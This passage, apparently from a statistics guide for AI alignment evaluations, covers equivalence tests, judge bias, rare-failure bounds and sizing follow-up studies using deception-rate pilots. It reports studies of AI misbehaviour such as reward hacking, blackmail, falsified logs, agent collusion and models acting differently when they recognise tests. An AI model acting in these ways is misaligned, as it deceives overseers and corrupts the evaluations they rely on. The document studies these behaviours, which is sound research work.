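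When researchers have no practical basis for a threshold, *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) suggests using the smallest effect they have enough power to detect. For the example pilot, that would be roughly 22 points at 80% power. This threshold reflects what the pilot can reliably detect, but a 15-point drop would count as too small to matter only because the team wrote just 50 prompts. Lakens offers the rule as a starting point for psychologists, who can rarely tell from their theories which effects are too small to count. An alignment team usually has a better basis for a threshold because it knows more about its costs.

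Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022), in *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, also recommend comparing an effect with the largest plausible one. The deception rate can't fall below zero, so honesty training could lower a starting rate of 30% by at most 30 points. A 10-point threshold is a third of that, which seems demanding but not absurd.

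The team should write down the threshold before the pilot, whichever method it uses. After seeing an 18-point drop, it will find it much easier to justify a threshold of 5 points.

### Comparing the interval with the threshold

With a threshold of 10 points, four constructed results lead to four different conclusions:

| Deceptive answers, without and with training | Drop | 95% interval | Conclusion |
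|---|---|---|---|
| 15 and 6 of 50 | 18 points | 2 to 33 | Real, importance undetermined |
| 150 and 60 of 500 | 18 points | 13 to 23 | Real and large enough |
| 1,500 and 1,400 of 5,000 | 2 points | 0.2 to 3.8 | Real and negligible |
| 6 and 2 of 20 | 20 points | −4 to 44 | Not established |

("Real" assumes that the judge is fair and the prompts are independent.)

The team can test its result against a drop of 10 points instead of zero. The estimate of 18 is only about one standard error above 10, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.16. The data are therefore quite compatible with a true drop too small to justify the training. With 500 prompts per arm, the same test gives a p-value below 0.001.

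If every effect size was equally plausible before the pilot, there is an 84% chance that the true drop exceeds 10 points. With the moderate prior from the discussion of shrinkage, the chance is about 57%. A team with that prior has learned that the training probably helps, but the chance that it helps enough to justify using it is only slightly better than even.

*PresenceBench* (2026), which evaluates how language models adapt to a user's state, contains an example of the fourth kind of result. Human raters found that responses failed a minimum safety standard in 6 of 72 cases in the benchmark's "correct-policy" arm and in 1 of 72 with the unmodified model. The difference is 6.9 percentage points, with an interval from −0.6 to 15.7 and a p-value of 0.116. The paper rightly treats the difference as a hypothesis for later study and claims neither that the policy harms safety nor that it improves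 it. Not claiming an improvement is as important as not claiming harm, because the data don't exclude a 15-point increase in safety failures, which would be alarming.

### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

A team can use an *equivalence test* to show that an effect is negligible. The usual version is *two one-sided tests* (TOST), which Lakens explains for psychologists. The team first chooses a range of effects it considers too small to matter, here anything between a 10-point rise and a 10-point drop in deception. It then tests two hypotheses, that the true drop is at least 10 points and that the true rise is at least 10 points. If it rejects both at the 0.05 level, it concludes that the true effect lies inside the range.

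Suppose a constructed study with 200 prompts per arm finds 60 deceptive answers without the training and 58 with it. The drop is 1 point, with a standard error of 4.56 points:

$$z_{\text{drop}} = \frac{1-10}{4.56} \approx -2.0 \qquad z_{\text{rise}} = \frac{1+10}{4.56} \approx 2.4$$

The p-values are about 0.024 and 0.008. Both must be below 0.05, and they are, so the team can conclude that any effect is smaller than 10 points. Checking that the 90% confidence interval, about −6.5 to 8.5 points, lies between −10 and 10 gives the same answer. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests cuts off 5% at one end.

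Lakens illustrates the method with a study in which people judged others more harshly after seeing organic food. The original study found a large effect with 21 people in each condition. A replication with 184 people found average judgements of 5.25 and 5.22 on a 7-point scale. The researchers set their bounds at 0.384 scale points, an effect that the original study would have had a 33% chance of detecting. They could reject any larger effect in either direction (p = 0.004), which is more informative than reporting only that the difference wasn't significant.

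An effect can pass an equivalence test and also differ significantly from zero, as in the 5,000-prompt study above. If the team only wants to know whether the training falls short of a worthwhile improvement, it can skip the test for a rise.

Equivalence tests need a lot of data. If both models in the example pilot had deceived on 15 of 50 prompts, the 90% interval would have run from −15 to 15 points, so the team could not have ruled out a 10-point effect. A study with two independent arms, each with a true failure rate of 30%, needs about 360 prompts per arm for an 80% chance of passing an equivalence test with a 10-point threshold, according to Lakens's formula. A 5-point threshold requires about 1,440 per arm.

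### Small effects at large scale

Cutting the deception rate from 1% to 0.9% gives a Cohen's h of 0.01, a twentieth of the value Cohen called small. But if a service handles 10 million conversations a day (an illustrative figure) and each gives the model one chance to deceive, the cut prevents 10,000 deceptive answers a day.

The classic argument for taking such effects seriously comes from baseball. In 1985 Robert Abelson calculated how strongly a major-league player's batting skill is related to the outcome of a single turn at bat, and was astonished to get a correlation of only 0.056. This is known as Abelson's paradox, because teams pay millions of dollars more for a player who gets a hit 30% of the time than for one who gets a hit 20% of the time. Funder and Ozer explain that a player bats about 550 times in a season, so the better player gets about 55 more hits.

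Psychologists disagree about how far this argument extends. *Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term* shows that small departures from Abelson's assumptions can greatly change the long-term effect, which may even be smaller than the effect on one occasion. In *Not all effects are indispensable*, Anvari, Kievit and colleagues looked at 48 papers that cited a recent defence of small effects. Of these, 31 cited it to justify the importance of a finding, and none of the 48 considered arguments against that importance. Anvari and colleagues want researchers to state which mechanisms would enlarge an effect in practice and which would counteract it. With a chat model, for example, users might counteract the effect by rephrasing a request until they get the answer they wanted.

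The argument that small effects matter at scale is stronger for deceptive answers than for most effects in psychology, because it does not require showing that small influences accumulate in a person. If the reduction in the rate of deceptive answers persists in use, the number avoided is that reduction times the number of conversations.

However, scale multiplies side effects as well. If the training that prevents 10,000 deceptive answers a day also makes 0.5% of answers less helpful, it produces 50,000 worse answers a day. In the formula for the smallest effect of interest, having more conversations reduces only one-off costs, such as the training bill, by spreading them over more prompts. A huge user base is therefore a good reason to spend a fixed amount on a tiny improvement, but not to accept a side effect on every answer. *Meaningful Associations Redux* makes a similar point about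 aspirin, whose small effect on the risk of heart attacks is worthwhile largely because the drug is cheap and has few side effects.

An effect can also look small only because the sample is full of cases with no room for improvement. Primbs and colleagues compare aspirin to a bulletproof vest, which has a large effect on people who get shot but almost none when the average includes millions of people who never do. If a model deceives on only 1% of ordinary prompts, an intervention that eliminated deception would lower the overall rate by just 1 percentage point. Pressure prompts like those in the example pilot show the effect much more clearly, as testing the vest on people who get shot would, but a team has to know how often such prompts occur before it can say how much the intervention helps overall.

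### A small effect with a very small p-value

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) is an early example from alignment research. In a debate, two copies of a model argue for different answers to a question, and a weaker or less informed judge picks one. Researchers hope this will let people supervise systems whose work they can't check directly. In this study, the debaters were copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had read a short story. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo, saw only the debaters' arguments and the passages they quoted.

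After Arnesen and colleagues trained the debaters to win, the judge was right 4 percentage points more often, with p < 0.000001. They call the relationship between debating skill and the judge's accuracy "small but significant".

The p-value is lower than a simple before-and-after comparison could give. The test had 433 questions, so 4% is about 17 questions. If the judge had given one verdict per question before and after training, and all 17 changes had been improvements, the exact paired test would give p = 0.000015. The calculation must have used more information, such as several verdicts per question or results from several stages of training. If it treated repeated verdicts on the same question as independent, the p-value overstates the evidence.

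Whether a 4-point difference matters depends on the decision. The judge was still wrong on about a fifth of the questions, which matters to anyone who wants to rely on it. Someone choosing between methods would compare debate with alternatives such as "double consultancy", in which the judge reads a case for each answer side by side but neither side sees or responds to the other. Averaged over the stages of training, accuracy was 75% with double consultancy and 77% with debate.

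For someone deciding whether debate deserved further research, the direction of the effect mattered more than its size. Training models to debate made the judge more accurate, but training a single model to persuade the judge without an opponent did not. If that trend continued with stronger models, the 4-point gain would grow. Arnesen and colleagues see signs that more training would help, but they stress that debate has a mixed record and that they tested only reading comprehension.

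### When a small effect is only bias

The best reply to the scale argument is that a small measured effect may not exist at all. Funder and Ozer defend small effects but acknowledge that they are more likely than large ones to be entirely artefacts. Primbs and colleagues think many psychological measures are too crude to separate small effects from measurement error.

An AI judge's errors can also create an apparent effect where there is none. Suppose the true deception rate is 1% for both the original and the fine-tuned model, and the judge catches every deceptive answer. It also wrongly flags 0.5% of the original model's honest answers but, because of a slight change in tone, only 0.4% of the fine-tuned model's. The measured deception rate then falls by about 0.1 percentage points, and the team announces that it has prevented 10,000 deceptive answers a day, even though the true rate hasn't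 changed.

This bias would hardly affect an 18-point estimate, but here it accounts for the whole result, and checking for it is expensive. People would have to label about 70,000 honest answers from each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between false-flag rates of 0.5% and 0.4%. The study itself would need about 150,000 prompts per arm to have the same chance of detecting a real fall from 1% to 0.9%, and few teams would pay for both the labeling and the study.

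A small effect is more believable when a fixed rule scores the answers, because a rule that only checks whether an answer matches isn't affected by tone. When an AI judge scores free-form answers, a reasonable default is to disregard any difference smaller than the judge's plausible bias between arms, however low the p-value.

### Rare, severe failures

All the measures so far count every failure equally. Suppose 14 of the original model's 15 deceptive answers were flattery and one misstated the safe dose of a medicine. If the training removed nine of the flattering answers but left the one about the dose, deceptive answers would fall by 60%, but most of the potential harm would remain.

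Even a much larger reduction may not be enough when a single failure can do serious damage. In the automated-researcher study, the best method against reward hacking closed 96% of the gap to a perfect score. That is excellent for most purposes, but a system that acts millions of times a day could still do a lot of harm in the remaining 4%. For failures like these, the team needs to know how often they still happen more than how much the method reduced them.

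Small pilots say very little about low rates, even if the fine-tuned model deceives on none of the 50 prompts. A model with true failure rate $p$ passes $n$ independent trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the clean result doesn't reject at the 0.05 level:

$$(1-p)^{50} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 5.8\%$$

This is a one-sided 95% upper bound, so it is a little lower than the 7% upper limit of the two-sided Wilson interval. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend a shortcut to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. For more than about 30 cases, the upper bound is roughly $3/n$, which gives 6% for 50 prompts.

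The team therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that the rate is below 0.1%, or about 4,700 trials if one failure occurs. A model's true failure rate also has to be well below 0.1% for it to pass reliably. With a true rate of 0.05%, it would complete 3,000 trials without a failure only about 22% of the time.

A clean result from 50 prompts barely distinguishes a model that never fails from one that fails once in 1,000 prompts, because the second would also pass all 50 about 95% of the time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) shows that for any maximum number of trials and any required strength of evidence, there is a harm rate below which a clean result is too weak as evidence, however varied the prompts are. A stricter judge that also flags borderline answers can make the problem common enough to measure, but the team would then have to show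 that borderline answers and severe failures rise and fall together.

An upper bound is also a poor estimate. A team that used 6% in its cost calculation could reject a model that almost never fails. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that such caution can lead to worse decisions later, and that analysts should use what they already know about the likely rate. Priors designed to assume nothing don't solve the problem, because they give different estimates. After 50 clean prompts, treating all rates as equally likely beforehand gives an expected rate of 1.9%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 1.0%. A team's prior knowledge may also be poor, so the team should at least check whether a more pessimistic prior would change its decision.

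An average failure rate can hide concentrated failures. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) sampled three answers for each combination of prompt and model. About 82% of the combinations showed no failures, but the average failure rate was about 14% because a few combinations failed repeatedly. Three clean answers to a prompt are little evidence that it is safe, since the upper bound on its failure rate is still 63%.

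Two other approaches try to estimate how often rare failures occur without running millions of ordinary trials. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) constructs an unsafe version of the model and uses it to estimate how often the safe version would produce the same harmful outputs. It found that many of these outputs are too rare to show up in ordinary testing but would still occur at the scale of deployment. The method requires access to the model's weights and relies on an AI judge to identify harmful outputs.

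*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely each test query is to elicit a behaviour, fits a curve to the riskiest queries, and extends that curve to the far larger number of queries expected in deployment. This can show a team that its worst query in a million is likely to be much worse than its worst in a thousand. The forecast assumes that future queries will resemble the test queries, so a team that tests only the 50 pressure prompts it wrote would be extrapolating from the wrong population.

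## Does an effect found in a pilot carry over to larger models and real use?

Applying the example pilot's 18-point effect outside the test is also extrapolation. The interval of 2 to 33 points accounts for the chance involved in drawing these 50 prompts rather than another 50 like them, but not for a different base model, a different kind of prompt, further training, or users who behave differently from the people who wrote the test.

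A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose the training's true effect in another model differs from its effect in the tested one with a standard deviation $\tau$ of 10 points (an illustrative figure), and is as likely to be larger as smaller. The standard error for predicting the effect in the other model is then

$$\sqrt{SE^2+\tau^2} = \sqrt{7.9^2+10^2} \approx 12.7$$

and the 95% interval runs from about −7 to 43 points. With 5,000 prompts per arm, the interval for the tested model would shrink to between 16 and 20 points, but the interval for the other model would still run from about −2 to 38. A very precise estimate can therefore be almost useless for a model the team hasn't tested. A pilot on one model can't estimate $\tau$ either, so the best evidence comes from interventions that someone has tried again in a new setting.

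### Training a model on documents about well-behaved AI

Much of the text about AI that language models learn from describes AI going wrong. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text makes models behave worse, and whether documents about well-behaved AI make them behave better. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text in a stage called *midtraining*. One model got ordinary text, and another also got millions of synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and does the right thing.

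The test had 4,174 questions, each offering two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make that successor loyal to either the developers' goals or the model's own. A language model wrote 2,671 questions from articles about AI safety, and the researchers generated about 2,800 documents about well-behaved AI for each of these questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so the researchers could use them to test whether the effect extended to situations the documents didn't cover.

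The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action. *Post-training* is the later training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant.

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Ordinary, with most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% | 13% |
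| Ordinary, plus documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% | 27% |

The first column shows the fall from 45% to 9% reported in the paper's abstract. If the questions were independent, the 95% interval for that fall would be about 33 to 38 points. Tice and colleagues instead report the variation across eight ways of laying out the same questions, which is only 1 or 2 points per model. Neither figure includes variation between training seeds, because each model cost about $35,000 to train and the researchers trained one per condition. A lucky run is still unlikely to explain the fall, because the researchers added such documents in six ways, varying the stage and the surrounding text, and all six models chose the misaligned action at most 9% of the time before post-training.

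So within this setting the effect is large and almost certainly real. But the 45% and 9% describe models before post-training, which companies don't normally offer to the public as assistants. After post-training, the rate fell from 35% to 13%, or from 34% to 9% with a system prompt that told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. When the researchers added the documents only during midtraining, the rate without that system prompt fell from 35% to 24%. A developer with a better standard training process might gain much less from the documents, since OLMo 3, an openly available model of about the same size, chose the misaligned action on 15% of the questions under the same conditions.

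### OpenAI's follow-up

In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), Tomek Korbak and colleagues tried some of the same documents on a model similar to o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on 230,000 about misbehaving AI, and a third on neither. All three then went through reasoning training, which rewards correct answers in areas such as mathematics and coding. The team left out safety training because it could have masked or amplified the documents' effect.

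On the original multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked as expected, with the model trained on good examples the most aligned and the one trained on bad examples the least. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions, while all three models were much more aligned in absolute terms. A model that already picks the aligned action most of the time has less room to improve, which could explain some of the shrinkage.

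The models' ranking did not hold on seven chat tests, which included tests of deception in real ChatGPT conversations and willingness to blackmail. The model trained on good examples and the one trained on bad examples scored about the same on five of the tests. The model trained on good examples did better on blackmail, and the one trained on bad examples did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. Both scored at least as well as the third model on every test.

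On agent tasks, where a model takes a series of actions instead of answering a question, results varied from test to test. The model trained on good examples was the most aligned on two tests, which looked for falsified logs and collusion between AI agents, but the least aligned on one that involved checking long documents. The three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

### What the follow-up shows

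The follow-up had only one training run per condition, so it can't separate the documents' effect from ordinary variation between runs. Even if the documents did nothing, the three models would come out in the expected order by chance one time in six. The original study makes chance a less plausible explanation for the multiple-choice result, but there is no earlier study to help interpret the chat and agent results. To claim that the documents don't help on agent tasks, OpenAI would need an equivalence test and enough runs to pass it.

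The intervention had changed as well:

- OpenAI used about 340 million tokens of documents, roughly 6% of what the original model had received over its whole training.
- It added them in a separate step after pretraining, whereas the original study's main model had them from the start.
- It used reasoning training, which the original study had not tried, and no safety training, which the original study had included.

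Any of these changes could have weakened the effect, as could the larger model or the harder tests. The fairest comparison is probably with the original study's midtraining-only model, which was about 76% aligned after post-training. OpenAI seems to have made the same comparison, since it gives about 75% as the earlier result for aligned models.

The model trained on bad examples provides the strongest evidence against the original explanation. If documents work by teaching a model how AIs are expected to behave, good and bad examples should change its behaviour in opposite directions, but on the chat tests they mostly didn't. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may make alignment a more prominent topic for the model, so that it picks up good behaviour more easily in later training. If the team had only compared good examples with no examples, it would have seen gains on some chat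 tests and could have misread them as evidence that good role models work.

The original study already contained a hint of this. After post-training, the model trained with bad examples throughout chose the misaligned action 27% of the time, compared with 35% for the ordinary model. But when the researchers added the bad examples only late in training, the rate was about 45%, so prominence can't be the whole explanation either.

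One of the original researchers responded fairly positively to the follow-up, noting that the differences on multiple-choice questions had persisted after much heavier training and that a few agent tests close to the documents' subject matter had improved. The researcher also accepted that going from descriptions of good behaviour to good behaviour in agent tasks seems harder, and that most of the benefit may come from prominence. The team had built the dataset in about three days to answer a narrow question, so better documents might have a larger effect.

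The two studies are much stronger evidence about how models answer multiple-choice questions than about AI behaviour in general. The follow-up gives developers good reason not to expect a 36-point improvement in a product. But it doesn't show that the method fails, because nobody has yet tested the original version, with documents included throughout pretraining, on a model of that kind.

### Later training and other models

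*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* changed fewer things at a time. Its models assign trading crews to shipping runs in a fictional world, either by picking the cheapest crew or by following a charter with rules about fairness. The researchers trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice, so the examples did not show which motive was right. When the two conflicted in the test, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

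The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. A small change to one stage of training had mostly removed an effect that looked overwhelming at the stage before. Researchers who tested the model only straight after the intervention would have missed this, and commercial models usually go through several more stages.

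The type of later training mattered too. In another model, the documents increased charter-following by 34 points after fine-tuning on examples, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of showing it examples. (The model answered without reasoning first in both cases.)

Results also differed between models. For two charter rules that appeared in the documents but not in the later examples, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the 110-billion-parameter model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. In a 4-billion-parameter model, the documents had no effect on behaviour at any dose. A pilot on the smallest model would have led a team to drop an intervention that had an effect in the larger ones. People often worry about the opposite case, in which an effect found in a small model vanishes in a larger one.

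The shipping task is artificial and the researchers rarely repeated a training run, but the drop from 90% to 13% still seems convincing because a similar reversal happened when they swapped the motives and when they used other model sizes. We can't tell from the experiment how often real training data contains the equivalent of that 2%.

The effects of some interventions carry over beyond the setting where they were found. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Spec Midtraining* that training models on documents discussing the specification for their behaviour substantially reduced misaligned behaviour in agent tasks. They also report that two models with identical later alignment training could adopt different values depending on the specification in the documents. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios improved aligned behaviour on dozens of benchmarks,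 including in areas outside the training. Because some effects carry over and others may not, it is harder to guess from a pilot alone whether its effect will.

### Does the score measure deception?

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score measures the trait it is supposed to measure. A write-up of the example pilot would call its score "deception". But even if the AI judge labels every answer correctly, the model may have learned something narrower than honesty, such as how to answer prompts like those in the pilot.

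When Anthropic trained a model on ethical dilemmas similar to those in one of its tests for agents, the rate of misaligned behaviour on the test fell, but scores on separate automated audits did not improve. Anthropic calls such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Training on documents about the principles it wants the model to follow, and on stories about AIs behaving admirably, did improve behaviour outside the training situations.

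A poor measure can also hide an effect. A model's statements about its values, for example, are easy to measure but are weak evidence of how it will behave. In the shipping experiment, the researchers asked the charter-trained models about the charter in ordinary chat. One model followed the charter 90% of the time and another only 13%, but they knew the rules about equally well and were about equally likely to say that they preferred following rules to making a profit. A pilot that relied on those questions would have missed the difference in their behavior.

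Tice's team checked its test in two ways. First, the researchers told GPT-5.2 to be helpful, honest and harmless, and it chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time. When they told it to choose as a misaligned AI would, it chose that action 99% of the time, so the questions have clear right answers. Second, models that the researchers had fine-tuned on harmful advice did much worse on the test, as they should if the test detects misalignment.

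Those checks support using the test to measure obvious misalignment. But the 99% shows that a capable model can easily tell which answer is aligned, so a high score may reflect that knowledge more than any tendency to act on it. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that two-option questions are simplistic and that their small models couldn't handle realistic agent tasks. Their other results suggest that the change was fairly narrow. Scores on a standard set of personality traits barely moved, and training on harmful advice made the models with good examples broadly misaligned, as it did the others.

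### When a model recognises a test

*Evaluation awareness* means that a model behaves differently because it picks up signs of being tested. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes incidental dependence, such as overfitting to the typical wording of tests, from strategic dependence, such as pursuing different objectives in tests and in use. Any regular difference between test prompts and real ones can be enough to produce either form, even if the model can't reliably identify tests.

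It is easy to see how this could produce the whole result of the example pilot. Suppose that both the original and the fine-tuned model deceive on 37.5% of pressure prompts that they take for real, and never on prompts that they recognise as tests. All the fine-tuning did was make tests easier to recognise:

| Arm | Prompts recognised as tests | Deception on the rest | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
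| Without the intervention | 20% | 37.5% | 30% |
| With the intervention | 68% | 37.5% | 12% |

The pilot shows an 18-point improvement, but users who put the model under the same pressure see none. Adding more prompts of the same kind would not correct this discrepancy, just as it would not correct for a biased judge.

Test awareness can also hide a real improvement. Suppose the training cuts deception on unrecognised prompts from 37.5% to 15%, but both models recognise 90% of the prompts as tests and answer those honestly. The measured rates are then 3.75% and 1.5%, or about two deceptive answers versus one in a pilot of 50 prompts. The team would probably abandon the intervention, even though it prevents more than half of the deception in real use.

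Both cases are constructed, and how often real alignment results arise this way is unknown. OpenAI raises the possibility for its own midtraining experiments, because documents full of AI safety scenarios could teach a model to recognise safety tests. It leaves measuring this to future work. The same concern applies to any intervention whose training data resembles the test.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes two ways to measure a model's awareness that it is being tested. One counts how often the model mentions in its reasoning or answer that it may be in a test. This misses any recognition the model doesn't put into words. The other asks the model directly to tell test transcripts from real ones. This measures whether the model can spot a test when asked, but not whether it does so unprompted or acts on it.

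Comparing only the answers in which the model doesn't say it suspects a test can mislead a team. The training may have changed how often the model mentions this suspicion, so the remaining prompts may differ between the arms. Counting the mentions in each arm is still worthwhile. If the fine-tuned model mentions tests far more often than the original, the team has a good reason to distrust the improvement.

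More realistic prompts can reduce a model's awareness that it is being tested, but only up to a point. The UK case study notes that some awareness may be unavoidable, because many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform in real use. A model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone, however convincing the details are. Everyday deception is easier to test realistically. OpenAI's test for deception in chat removes identifying details from real ChatGPT conversations and has the model write the next reply. The test can compare two models under realistic conditions, but its failure rate isn't the rate that users encounter, because the company picks conversations that tend to elicit deception.

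### From tests to real use

Real use can also produce failures that existing tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long-running tasks behaved in unwanted ways when staff began using it. The company's pre-deployment tests had not captured these behaviors, and OpenAI paused access. The company traces part of the problem to the model's persistence, which gives it more opportunities to take an unwanted action. OpenAI restored limited access after building new tests from these failures and adding monitoring that covers a whole run.

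The example pilot is much further from real use than those tests were. Each of its 50 prompts gets one answer, so it can't show what the model does after an hour of failed attempts at a task or when a user pushes back for the fifth time. The automated-researcher study was far larger and used audits over several turns, but Anthropic describes such audits as only proxies for real-world misalignment. Its researchers also did not test whether the gains would persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

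## What should a pilot decide, and how large should the next study be?

No set of 50 prompts can establish how a model will behave in use, so a team usually uses a pilot to decide what to do next. It can drop the honesty training, repair the test or pay for a larger study. Clinical researchers have argued for years about which decisions like these a small first trial can support.

### Testing the study, not the treatment

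The usual advice in medicine is to use a pilot to check whether the main study is feasible, and to leave testing the treatment to the main study. In *A tutorial on pilot studies*, Thabane, Ma and colleagues (2010) recommend checking, for example, how many eligible patients agree to take part and whether they understand the questionnaires, and setting the criteria for success beforehand. One pilot in intensive care required that 98.5% of patients get the study drug within 12 hours of being assigned to a group. The team can then decide, without estimating how much the drug helps, whether to stop, change the protocol, continue with close monitoring or continue as planned.

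Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, calls pilots "next to worthless" for estimating effect sizes. He illustrates this with studies that compared the vocabularies of old and young adults. Together, they suggest that older adults know more words, but studies with about 20 people gave differences ranging from 1.5 standard deviations in favour of the young to 2.5 in favour of the old. A researcher who has run only one such study can't tell where in that range it falls.

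Researchers often use the pilot's effect to decide on the main trial anyway. *Should treatment effects be estimated in pilot and feasibility studies?* (Sim, 2019) reviews the rules they use. The simplest is to proceed if the estimate reaches the smallest effect of interest. Sim cites simulations in which that threshold was 0.25 standard deviations. The rule sent 19% of treatments with no effect to a full trial and stopped 19% of treatments whose true effect was twice the threshold.

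A pilot's confidence interval is an unreliable basis for deciding whether to run a main trial. Sim simulated 20 pilots of one treatment that worked well. When the whole interval had to lie above the threshold, only 11 pilots led to a main trial. When the interval only had to include the threshold or lie above it, all 20 did. But small studies pass this looser rule easily, because their intervals are wide enough to include almost any threshold. For example, if a model gave 3 deceptive answers to 10 prompts without the training and 2 with it, the interval for the reduction would run from about −28 to 48 percentage points, so the training would pass.

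### Using a pilot as a screen

Lee and colleagues agree that pilots should focus on estimation and feasibility, but they also see a place for a preliminary look at benefit. Besides relaxed significance thresholds, they describe a *go/no-go rule*, under which the team proceeds only if the probability of a worthwhile effect is high enough, for instance 75%. In the example pilot, with 10 points as the threshold for a worthwhile effect, that probability was 84% if all effects were equally plausible beforehand but about 57% with a moderate prior. The choice of prior would therefore determine whether the pilot met the 75% cutoff, so the team has to choose its prior in advance too.

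Sim allows pilot estimates in a formal decision if a Bayesian model combines them with other solid information, so the two positions are fairly close. Much depends on how many candidates a team has. A clinical team usually has one treatment and faces a decision it can't easily reverse, while an alignment team may have thirty ideas and money to follow up five.

For a pilot with 50 prompts per arm and a starting rate of 30%, a normal approximation gives these chances of passing two possible screens:

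| True drop | Passes if the estimate is at least 10 points | Passes if the estimate is at least 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 16% | 37% |
| 5 points | 33% | 59% |
| 10 points | 55% | 79% |
| 18 points | 87% | 97% |

Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate interventions lower deception by 18 points and the rest do nothing. The 10-point screen would pass about 87 of the working ones and 147 of the useless ones. The teams would run 234 follow-ups instead of 1,000, and 37% of them would test something that works, compared with 10% without the screen. The screen is useful even though no single pilot is reliable. But if the working interventions lowered deception by only 10 points, the screen would reject nearly half of them.

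### What carries over to AI

An alignment study can fail for practical reasons. The original model may rarely deceive on the new prompts, the judge may misgrade answers because of the fine-tuned model's style, or the scoring program may be unable to read the format of the answers. A pilot of a few dozen prompts can reveal any of these problems. *Visible but Not Avoided* (2026), a study of language models that re-propose options already rejected, used ten early calls only to check that its program could read the replies, and left them out of every analysis.

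The clinical objection to estimating effects is weaker when each prompt takes little time. Sim objects to pilots that nobody sized for precision, and most clinical pilots are small because patients are scarce. If a suitable test set already exists, an alignment team can run 500 prompts in an afternoon, and the estimate would be precise enough to act on, at least for that model and that kind of prompt. Fifty prompts is a sensible number when each one takes an expert half an hour, but not when the team stopped there out of habit.

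Training runs can cost far more, as Tice and colleagues' $35,000 models did, so the number of runs researchers can afford often limits a study of a training method.

### Sizing the next study

Suppose the team decides on a follow-up. The standard formula for two independent arms of equal size, which Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give with worked examples, is

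$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of prompts per arm, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the failure rates the team expects without and with the intervention. The 1.96 comes from the 0.05 threshold and the 0.84 from the target of 80% power.

Using the pilot's own rates to calculate the next study's sample size is likely to make that study too small, because significant estimates from small pilots tend to be too large. With rates of 30% and 12%, the formula gives about 76 prompts per arm, half as many again as the pilot had. If the true drop is only 8 points, from 30% to 22%, a study of that size has about 20% power. Four times out of five, it would not find a significant drop and would appear to contradict the pilot, when the only mistake was the sample size. The team would need about 470 prompts per arm for 80% power.

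Sim notes that a pilot may hint at the size of the effect a study will find, but not at what size is worth finding. The team should therefore size the follow-up on the smallest effect of interest. With the 10-point threshold, $p_2$ is 20% and the formula gives about 290 prompts per arm. If the true drop is 18 points, the larger study is still useful, because its interval would extend about 6.5 points either side of the estimate.

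A study with an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point drop may be too small to show that the drop is at least 10 points. If the true drop is 18 points, the team needs about 390 prompts per arm for an 80% chance that the whole 95% interval lies above 10. If the true drop is 12 points, it needs about 7,000 per arm, and it is usually better to accept that the decision is close than to run a study that large.

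When only single published studies are available, Naqvi and colleagues also suggest the cautious choice of planning for the lower end of the reported interval. For the example pilot, that is a 2-point drop, which the team doesn't care about, and detecting it would take about 8,000 prompts per arm by the formula. Their other suggestion, to plan for *precision* by choosing how wide an interval the team can tolerate, is more useful. Estimating a drop from 30% to 20% to within 5 points either way takes about 570 prompts per arm.

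### What the pilot can contribute to the calculation

The formula also needs the original model's failure rate, which a pilot does help estimate. The 15 deceptive answers out of 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 44%. Over that range, detecting a 10-point drop takes between about 185 and 370 prompts per arm. By contrast, true drops of 2 and 30 points, both roughly compatible with the pilot, would require about 8,000 and 20 prompts per arm. The twofold uncertainty from the failure rate is manageable, and the team can re-estimate that rate partway through the follow-up without looking at the difference between the arms.

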